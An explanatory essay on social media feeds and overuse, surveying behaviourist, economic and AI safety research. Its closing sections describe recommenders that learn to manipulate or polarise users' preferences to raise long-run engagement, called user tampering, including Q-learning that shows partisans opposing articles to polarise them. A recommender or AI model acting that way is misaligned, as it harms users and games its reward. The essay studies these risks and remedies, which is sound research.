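Some people in the industry have described their own products in these terms. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) reports that Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, acknowledged that behaviourist research on reinforcement had inspired the app's algorithms. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018) quotes Facebook's former president Sean Parker, who said that the company gave users "a little dopamine hit" through likes and comments so that they would contribute more, and called this a "social validation feedback loop". These remarks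 are good evidence of what the designers intended, but weaker evidence that it worked for the reason they gave.

Tristan Harris made the comparison of phones to slot machines famous. getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker* describes his growing discomfort, while still at Google, with "hijacking techniques", the digital version of adding sugar, salt and fat to junk food. In a 2016 essay, reported in B&T's *Ex-Googler Attacks Tech World For Hijacking People's Minds*, Harris wrote that people who take out their phones to check for notifications are playing a slot machine. The essay, quoted in Ambrosia for Heads' *This Is Your Brain On Technology*, also proposed that Apple and Google turn intermittent rewards into more predictable ones.

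Harris told PBS that Twitter made users wait two or three seconds before showing them how many new notifications they had, and that the delay built up anticipation. He may be right, but the delay could also have an ordinary technical cause. By 2018 Harris was calling the phone a "remote mind-control device" (Nusca, 2018, *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*). Seaver criticised both companies and their critics for this behaviourist picture of users.

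### A machine that learns its player

Unlike a slot machine, a recommender can adapt to what each person likes. If one person stays for football and another for arguments about parenting, it can adjust their feeds within minutes. Ge and colleagues describe a loop in which a person's behavior changes the feed they see next, and that feed may then change their attention and mood.

Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, built a simulation of this. Their recommender chooses among four kinds of content and learns which one its simulated user accepts. The user learns too, with a mixture of habit and planning:

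**value of an action = β × (value from planning) + (1 − β) × (value from habit)**

A user with a high β relies mostly on planning, which takes into account the after-effects of long sessions. The researchers ran 900 simulations for each setting. More planning produced fewer "addicted" users, and the recommender reliably identified the content its user found most rewarding. When the researchers hid the healthy state from users, so they could not learn what they were missing, many more became addicted, even with β at 0.5.

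The simulation shows that an adaptive feed could exploit people who don't see the costs of using it. But it uses no human data, and it defines addiction so broadly that any simulated user who fails to follow the best available policy counts as addicted, even one who is still learning.

### Do people post for likes?

In the best-known direct test, *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Lindström, Bellander and colleagues analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. They treated each post as a lever press in a Skinner box and the likes it received as the food reward.

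Posting takes effort, and posting often takes more of it. Waiting has a cost too, because the person misses out on likes in the meantime. In the animal-learning theory behind the model, someone who waits a time τ between posts pays an effort cost of C/τ and an opportunity cost of R̄τ, where C is how much effort bothers them and R̄ is their average rate of reward. The total is smallest when

**τ = √(C/R̄)**

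So people should post sooner when likes are plentiful. If the rate of reward quadruples, the best waiting time halves.

The learning model explained the timing of posts better than a constant posting rate for about 70% of the Instagram users. Their gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when their recent rate of reward was high. Something else could cause both. For example, a person on holiday may post more often and also take more likeable photos. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post got 0–9 likes than when it got 10–19.

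This is decent evidence that likes affect posting, but it doesn't test the slot-machine mechanism, because likes were about equally unpredictable in both conditions and only their average number changed. Higher rewards can also lead people to do more of something without any compulsion.

da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted the same kind of model to data from 16,613 Instagram users. Adolescents' average learning rate, which measures how strongly they respond to likes, was 44% higher than adults', but the standardised difference was only 0.08. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. In a separate experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults', but the number of likes had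 no detectable effect on how quickly people posted.

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. A model combining reward learning and habit fitted best, outperforming the 2021 model. Habit here means continuing to post at one's recent pace regardless of likes. The most frequent posters were also the most habitual, which counts against the view that the heaviest users chase rewards hardest. If this holds more widely, making rewards more predictable, as Harris proposes, might help these users less than changing the interface to break their routine. The researchers found no link between wellbeing and either habit or reward learning, and they left the study of scrolling to future work.

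### Losing track of time

The evidence on scrolling mostly concerns something like the machine zone. Baughan and colleagues gave 43 American Twitter users a custom app for four weeks and occasionally asked them whether they were using it without really paying attention. Eighteen agreed at least once. In interviews, some described a relaxing break and others felt they had wasted their time. One compared the experience to suddenly realising that they had forgotten they were driving.

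The app's home page showed posts in chronological order, so people could zone out even without a feed ranked for engagement. The researchers prefer the term "normative dissociation" to "addiction". It refers to an ordinary absorption that also happens with novels and films.

Other accounts are more like those of Schüll's gamblers. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), 53% of 30 participants said they spent longer on social media than they intended and lost track of time. A participant in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) would open an app to check a friend's message and end up scrolling for a few hours. Such reports are why researchers like Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, test ways of interrupting scrolling.

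But people may not misjudge time on a feed any more than they do elsewhere. Jiang, Yan and Yang (2025), in *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?*, had 56 students watch short videos on their own accounts and read articles, for about 5 or 16 minutes each. The students estimated the time no less accurately for the videos than for the articles, and those with more problematic viewing habits did no worse. The students also overestimated their weekly viewing, by about half on average. The study was small, and because the experimenters ended each session, it could not show whether the students would have stopped by themselves.

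### No coin and no payout schedule

The most obvious difference between a feed and a slot machine is that the feed is free. Its users can't lose the rent on it or keep playing to win back their losses, and these are a large part of what makes gambling so destructive. Schüll's work still partly supports the comparison. If gamblers in the zone mainly want to keep playing, then money matters to them less as a prize than as a limit on how long they can play. Patsy had to stop when the grocery money ran out. Feed users never have to stop for lack of money, so a feed may hold them for longer, even though each hour does much less damage.

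Feeds also have no known reward schedule. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, and says that showing this would take design evidence companies have not published. The TikTok and X formulas described earlier don't set how often users are rewarded. They rank posts by how well the system predicts they will do, so a dull video is usually a failed prediction. If the predictions were perfect, every video would please the user and the reward would no longer be uncertain.

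This objection works well against the claim that companies ration good videos on purpose, but less well against the mechanism, because an animal on a variable schedule responds to the pattern of rewards and not to anyone's intentions. However, unpredictable rewards are also common in fishing, second-hand bookshops and conversation. *Digital Being* (2024) concedes that offline social life is often unpredictable, and puts more weight on how quickly a feed can supply novelty. That explanation is more plausible, but it relies less on Skinner's schedules and more on speed and abundance.

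The comparison with addiction also suggests that people should crave a feed when they can't have it. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* (2023) found no increase in people's desire to use social networks after a week of restriction, whether the researchers asked them directly or used an indirect test.

The evidence lacks an experiment on unpredictability itself. Researchers could give two groups feeds with equally good videos on average, but space the good ones evenly for one group and randomly for the other. If the slot-machine account is right, the group with random spacing should scroll for longer. Ge and colleagues say that direct experiments of this kind remain limited, and that existing work often can't separate the effect of unpredictability from those of novelty, quality and personalisation.

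## The economists' view: divided preferences and collective traps

Economists can explain unwanted scrolling without appealing to unpredictable rewards. They assume only that people sometimes do things in the moment that they would not have chosen in advance. If so, a company that infers what its users want from what they do will get some of it wrong, and can harm them while trying to please them.

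Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest eats nearly all of them without really noticing. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it. The guest may love them, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would more likely have been the right response.

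A feed ranked for engagement relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately model a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. The platform can see what users do, but not how much they benefit. A browser plug-in that re-ranked someone's feed on their behalf would face the same difficulty. So a company that switched from advertising to subscriptions would still have the problem, although the pursuit of profit may well make it worse.

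### An impulsive system and a patient one

In the model, a person sees one item after another, and two systems share control of whether to continue. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe a visit:

- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
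- **W** is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in that time.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from continuing.
- **p** is the probability that an item sets off system 1, so that the person goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", from the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

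At first the person gains v − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but the person can't leave until an item fails to set off system 1. That takes another p/(1−p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because the person gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two parts together gives

**expected length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)**

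**expected net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p)**

Suppose someone watches cooking videos with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. System 2 wants ten videos on average and gains 5 points from them. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish and nothing else changes.

| p | Unwanted videos | Length of a visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
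| 0.83 (5/6) | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

In the last row, System 2 can see that it would lose by opening the app, so the person stays away and engagement falls from 15 videos to none. A company that raised p little by little would see each test succeed until the user quit. Just before that point, engagement is at its highest and the user is no better off than if the app didn't exist. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

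This ending depends on the user forecasting correctly. Someone who believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 1 point per visit but actually loses 4, and may keep coming back.

Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Livelier editing might make a video both harder to leave and more enjoyable. If v rises with p as v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the net benefit is 5 points at p = 0, 6 at p = 0.5 and 4.2 at p = 0.8, and it drops below zero only near p = 0.9. A platform that wanted the best for this user would therefore make its videos somewhat moreish.

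Engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit when nobody is acting on impulse. People may spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on one short video that answers their question, even though each part of the series is worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform cannot easily tell whether its content meets these conditions.

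### Two changes that look the same

Suppose that a change to the ranking lengthens the average visit from 11 videos to 14. If this happened because p rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the user's benefit fell from 4 points to 1. Or q might have risen from 0.9 to about 0.92, because the new videos stay interesting for longer. System 2 would want 13 videos in that case, and the benefit would rise to 5.5. An A/B test would measure the three extra videos accurately in both cases, but it would not show which change had caused them.

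More data on session lengths doesn't help, because swapping p and q doesn't change the mix of short and long sessions. With v = 3 and W = 1, a session with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 lasts five items and is worth 7 points on average. If the two probabilities are swapped, the average session still lasts five items but is worth only 1 point.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking for evidence outside the session. A company could ask people how satisfied they were and check whether the longest visits were the best or the worst. It could also ask how long they had meant to stay (ten videos in the example). Even a modest number of answers could help the company learn which content it can safely rank by engagement. It should not simply try to minimise regretted time, because people who never open the app have no regretted time either.

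The basic model uses only the length of a visit and ignores all other signals, such as comments and shares. It also assumes that each item is drawn from the same pool and that today's viewing doesn't affect tomorrow's appetite. The second assumption is its biggest difference from accounts of addiction.

### Paying people to scroll less

The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not by how much. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure the gap. They define addiction in economic rather than clinical terms, as a combination of habit formation and a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

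The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. The economists recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't hint at the study's subject. An app on each phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not on TikTok.

To measure habit formation, the economists offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the people who had not been paid, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

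To measure self-control, the economists gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance, and in most cases they couldn't override it at once. Although they received no reward for using the tool, 78% set limits tight enough to constrain them and kept them into the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they expected to use their phones more than they would like without it.

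The best-known result is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the economists allow for habit. In their model, a stock of past use carries over from one period to the next:

**next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)**

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the habit fades. A larger stock makes further use more attractive, so temptation increases use today, which adds to the stock and increases use tomorrow. The estimate of 48 minutes is for the long run, after this feedback has levelled off. More than half of it comes from the model and depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade, so the 22 minutes are a safer figure.

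Even the 22 minutes could be too high. The surveys walked people through setting limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, and the economists expect that just offering the tool would have done less. People may also accept a commitment because they think the experimenters want them to. Allcott and colleagues reply that participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them most also reported more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. The study took place in the early months of the pandemic, an unusual time for screen use, but the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as conditions changed. The volunteers were not representative of American adults, but when the economists reweighted the sample to be more like the country, the estimated self-control problem became larger.

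Participants predicted their own use fairly well. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' picture of a user who can foresee being carried along by system 1, although underestimating future use makes people slightly more likely to come back.

Averages also hide large differences between people. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The people paid to cut down scored slightly higher on an index of wellbeing (0.09 standard deviations), mainly because they could concentrate better, but they showed no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

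None of this isolates the recommender's effect. The experiment didn't alter anyone's feed, and it counted web browsing along with Instagram. It shows that people use this group of apps more than they would choose to, and ranking may account for a large or small part of that. According to the brief, short video has also grown enormously since 2020, and the study has no data on anyone under 18.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can use a platform too much and still be glad to have it. But economists usually estimate that value by asking what people would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it.

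### When everyone else is there

A student who leaves Instagram alone loses more than Instagram. Friends go on making plans and jokes there, and the student misses them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that the usual measure counts the avoidance of this loss as a benefit of the product. They write u(1, X) for the wellbeing of someone who uses a platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for the wellbeing of someone who doesn't. A person is in a collective trap when

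**u(1, X) > u(0, X), but u(1, X) < u(0, 0)**

Using the platform is better for a person than being the one left out, but worse than if nobody used it. Even someone with perfect self-control could be caught in this trap.

In the summer of 2023 the researchers asked American college students a series of either-or questions, such as whether they would leave TikTok for four weeks for $100, and adjusted the sum until they knew each student's minimum to within $20. They said that a computer would then draw an offer, and that any student selected would be paid that amount to leave if it was above their minimum. Students therefore had no reason to overstate their minimum. Someone who would leave for $40 but demands $100 gets no more money when the computer offers $120, and misses a good deal when it offers $70.

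Next, the researchers asked students how much they would want to be paid to leave if everyone taking part at their university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked each student to choose whether all the participants, including that student, would leave for four weeks or stay. Students who wanted everyone to leave were then asked whether they would still want this if staying came with a payment of, for example, $60. The amount they were "willing to pay" was therefore money they would turn down, not money they would hand over.

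| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Payment they would give up so that everyone leaves | $24 | $6 |

TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users by the usual measure, but on average they would have given up $24 for everyone to leave it together. These figures imply that a user would lose $79, the sum of the two, by being off TikTok while everyone else stayed. Students who didn't use TikTok would have given up a similar amount, $65 on average, for the others to leave.

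The averages make the trap look more widespread than it was. Asked about a month away with their classmates, about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred everyone to leave, so a small majority of Instagram users wanted it to stay. The evidence that some users are trapped is stronger than any estimate of how many, because the share also depends on the question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' policy brief, reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users said this about Instagram. Abolishing an app is a bigger step than leaving it for a month with one's classmates, which may explain the lower figure for TikTok but can't explain the higher one for Instagram.

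The sample is a more serious problem. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all aged 18 to 30. Most of the Instagram users approached refused to take part, often because they didn't want to share their account names or to be offline while their friends were not. Of those who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The study therefore probably overstates how common the trap is among students, though 39% is still a large share for users of a popular product. It is also unclear how far the results apply to older people who use social media for other purposes, such as selling furniture on Facebook.

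The mass departure never happened, either, because the researchers had made it conditional on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and recruited far fewer. They admit that their wording may come close to deception. Participants in the Instagram study thought there was about a 45% chance that the departure would happen. Those who thought it more likely were keener for everyone to leave, which suggests that doubt weakened the responses.

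As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure with map apps, and students wanted to keep those for everyone. This makes it unlikely that the format of the questions produced the result. It doesn't rule out that students disapprove of TikTok in particular, or think that their classmates waste too much time on it, because people don't have those concerns about map apps. But when the researchers asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common reason was the fear of missing out. In the brief, 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave this reason.

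The middle row of the table shows a problem with organising a joint exit. When students imagined that the others had been asked to leave TikTok, they still wanted $39 to leave it themselves. They would have liked everyone to leave, but if the others were leaving, they preferred to stay. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking an agreement that benefits them all, so a pledge would need some way to enforce it. Parents face a milder version of the problem when they buy phones. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that Allcott and colleagues describe, asks families to delay giving a child a smartphone, and each pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed. Some of the researchers behind the trap study have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that organises shared time away from social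 media.

A collective trap doesn't require a recommender. Instagram could be one even with a chronological feed, as long as everyone's friends were on it. But the trap gives a company an unusual incentive to make life worse for people who stay away, because doing so can raise demand. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and that X blocks full threads. They also suggest that a company could choose notifications based on how anxious people would feel if they missed them. Such notifications would raise engagement, so a ranking system trained on engagement could learn to favor them without anyone having planned it.

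### Recommending what people value

Even if behaviour is a poor guide, recommending only the most worthwhile items fails because people may put them off when there are more tempting things to do, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of the three joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

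In their model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. People choose whichever option has the highest score:

**choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation**

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something off the platform. In the invented example below, λ is 0.4.

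| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Good drama | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Celebrity clips | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Elsewhere: another app | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Elsewhere: studying for an exam | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |

If the viewer's alternative is another app, recommending only the documentary yields 2 points of enrichment, because the viewer goes to the other app. Recommending the clips yields 3, and recommending the drama yields 7. The service should show the drama without the clips, because the viewer would pick the clips if both were there. If the alternative is studying, the drama would keep the student from 10 points of enrichment. The service should then show the documentary, which the student will ignore, or nothing at all, though a company's growth team would be unlikely to approve that.

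To use the model, a service has to estimate how tempting and how enriching each item is, neither of which it can observe directly. Anwar and colleagues combine people's choices with their ratings, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. An item that people often choose but rate poorly is probably tempting, and one they rate highly but seldom choose is probably enriching. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, their method did better than recommenders that ignored temptation. It has not yet been tested on live users, and it needs explicit ratings, which are scarce and noisy. They also say it suits Netflix and YouTube better than X or Instagram, where a person has consumed a post almost as soon as it appears.

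Researchers at Meta have looked for a signal that doesn't require ratings. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical models of the timing of events to separate users' engagement with a service from the value they get from it. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, the approach treats the probability that a user returns as a sign of longer-term satisfaction. This makes sense in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where only system 2 decides to open the app, but less sense in light of the two experiments. Allcott and colleagues found that past use increases later use through habit, and students in a collective trap return because their friends are there. The approach also comes close to the inference Seaver criticised, that people who stay are satisfied.

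A third approach is to ask people what, on reflection, they would like to see. *Compass* (2026) describes a video feed that does this through prompts as they scroll. The feed collects the answers on a page that users can edit. It keeps using those answers to correct its recommendations, since ordinary behavioural signals would gradually pull them away from what users said they wanted. Constant questions would spoil the browsing, so some prompts are less prominent than others.

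### Which self counts

All of these remedies favor the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but they assume this rather than prove it. One could object that the person who plans on Sunday evening to watch less is no more real than the tired person who wants another video on Wednesday. The planner may be repeating what respectable people are supposed to want, and doesn't have to sit through the dull evening that follows.

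*Recommended Selves* approaches the question through second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A person may want another video and also want not to want it. A system that tracks only behaviour will serve the first desire. On this view, the reflective self has authority because it has considered the other self's wishes and taken a position on them, whereas the impulse to keep scrolling involves no such judgement.

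That argument works best for people who do reflect on their use and disapprove of it. The limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment are useful evidence because they don't depend on assuming that less screen time is better. Participants chose the limits, lived with them for weeks and gave up money to keep them, so they had many chances to change their minds, including when they were tired. About 4% of those who had the tool opted out of limits permanently. The same evidence does not support a rule cutting everyone's use by a third, since many participants were content with their phone use as it was.

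Anwar and colleagues avoid the dispute by using enrichment to mean whatever a person genuinely wants, whether a stated preference or a long-term benefit. This simplifies the mathematics, but anyone building such a system must still decide what to measure. A rating given straight after a video, a plan made the week before and a judgement made a year later can all differ. In each of these models, a person's considered wishes also stay fixed while they scroll. If a feed can change those wishes too, a user might come to approve of every hour spent on it, and the gap that economists measure would close without the feed getting any better.

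## The AI safety view: a system that gains by changing its user

Some AI safety researchers think the main danger is that a feed will change what its users want. If a recommender is rewarded for engagement over weeks, it can increase its reward by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the argument famous in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the central passage. Russell says the solution for an algorithm designed to get as many clicks as possible is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he blames such algorithms for a resurgence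 of fascism.

There are two claims here, that the incentive exists and that feeds already act on it. Russell was more careful about the second in a 2022 interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*. He said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built" and that outsiders can't get the companies' data. The forum post accepts the first claim and doubts the second. It argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would be too small to distinguish from noise, or much smaller than the gain from matching their present tastes better. It adds that someone who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches more of it may only have learned that the channel exists.

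### Ten days of clicks

In an invented example of this incentive, a service shows one person one item a day. The person clicks on varied content half the time. They click on narrow content, all on one theme, only 20% of the time at first, but after three days of it their taste shifts and they click 90% of the time.

| | Varied content | Narrow content |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
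| Days 4–10 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 |
| Expected clicks | 5.0 | 6.9 |

A system that counts only the next click never starts showing the narrow content, because that content would get 0.2 clicks that day and the alternative would get 0.5. A system that adds up clicks over ten days does start. It loses 0.9 clicks in total over the first three days and gains 0.4 on each later day, so it is ahead by day six. Discounting later rewards can remove the incentive. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, narrow content still leads by 3.96 discounted clicks to 3.26, but with a factor of 0.7 it trails by 1.38 to 1.62.

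The software can do this without any concept of taste, as long as it learns from its logs that three days of one kind of item tend to precede a week of high engagement. The short-sighted system can also do harm. If something else, such as an election, gave this person the narrow taste, the system would keep showing items that match it, because 0.9 is higher than 0.5.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, trace the problem to who does the judging. A click on day eight comes from the person as they are that day, after the change. In their example, showing conspiracy theories to a man called Bob loses the system 100 points the first time, because he hates them. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist, and every later one earns 100 points, so the system is ahead by the third. They prove a general version for a simple case in which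 a person has one of two sets of preferences and can't change back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the original person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change.

Shortening the horizon doesn't solve this, because some harmful recommendations increase engagement only in the short run. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system has to account for later effects to avoid it. That was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

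### An incentive that training can hide or reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Machine learning usually assumes that software has no effect on where its data come from, but a recommender breaks that assumption. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and a false story may make the remaining readers keener on similar stories.

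A system may benefit from such a shift without learning to cause one, because its training never connects its choices to their later effects. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden and worry that engineers could reveal it by accident.

They demonstrated this with a small game. In each round the software either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in that round but loses a full point in the next. The designers want the software to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later, although the scoring had not changed.

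Companies do something similar when they compare versions of a feed and keep the one with the best retention. In the ten-day example, if one version of a short-sighted feed happened to open with three narrow days, a ten-day A/B test would pick it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that repeated retraining and tuning could in this way push even short-sighted systems towards long-run manipulation.

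Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Their assumed reader is very simple. Seeing an article at the top of the page always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks, so it could gain from readers who were merely predictable. (A recommender paid by the click would gain nothing from a reader who predictably clicked on nothing.)

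Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. In less accurate ones, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. The researchers had built in some drift, so the result concerns only how much a training method can add. They also tried moving the copies between environments, so that one copy's investment would benefit another. This worked in the game but failed on the news site.

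### The path through the user

Causal influence diagrams help to explain why common training methods leave the incentive in place. They use arrows to connect a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the system's reward. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it can gain reward by influencing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied this to feeds trained by reinforcement learning and found two kinds of path. Designers want this one:

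**recommendation → recorded response → reward**

But the diagram also contains this one:

**recommendation → user's opinions → later responses → later reward**

Opinions belong in the diagram because clicks don't fully reveal them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A designer can't remove the arrow from opinions to responses, because the system learns what users like from the way their opinions affect their responses.

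The term "user tampering" describes a recommender's policy of changing a user's opinions or tastes because this raises its own long-run reward. It resembles reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated, but most of the remedies researchers had already proposed for reward tampering don't transfer. When a feed changes its user, it changes part of the world it acts on and leaves the scoring intact, so a click still earns one point. Several of the remedies would also work only if users' opinions had no effect on the behaviour the system observes.

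One remedy does transfer, at least in theory. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. If that model kept the user's original tastes from the ten-day example, narrow content would bring a reward of 0.2 every day, and the system would gain nothing by changing the user. But the model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who took up politics of their own accord would keep getting a feed chosen for their old tastes.

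Removing the incentive to change users also doesn't guarantee that they stay as they were, because the system still has no incentive to avoid changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removed the incentive from Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site and found that the resulting system could still be unsafe in an unstable environment.

### Polarising simulated readers

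Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would find the unwanted path. Their recommender offers one simulated reader 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. A "strong left" reader starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The crucial assumption is that every article from the opposing side makes a partisan reader more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. This simplifies a finding from social media research that seeing many opposing views can polarise people.

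They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each choice in each situation. With left-wing readers, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It devoted most of the second quarter to right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and most of the second half to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrists, whom the articles couldn't polarise, mostly got what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with partisan readers who weren't used in training.

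Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have chosen differently in a world where its recommendations did not affect preferences. The run of right-wing articles meets this definition, because in such a world it would only have lost clicks.

But tampering gained the system few extra clicks. A simple baseline, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, collected about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at the harmful policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the baseline also polarised its readers by accident. About three of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side. A baseline that never showed opposing articles to partisans would have given a better measure of how many clicks tampering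 adds.

### Safe shifts and their price

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how a company could detect the problem before releasing a new system. They use "induced preference shifts" to mean the changes a recommender causes in its users' preferences. Since nobody can list all the bad shifts, they proposed naming some "safe shifts" and flagging whatever departs from them.

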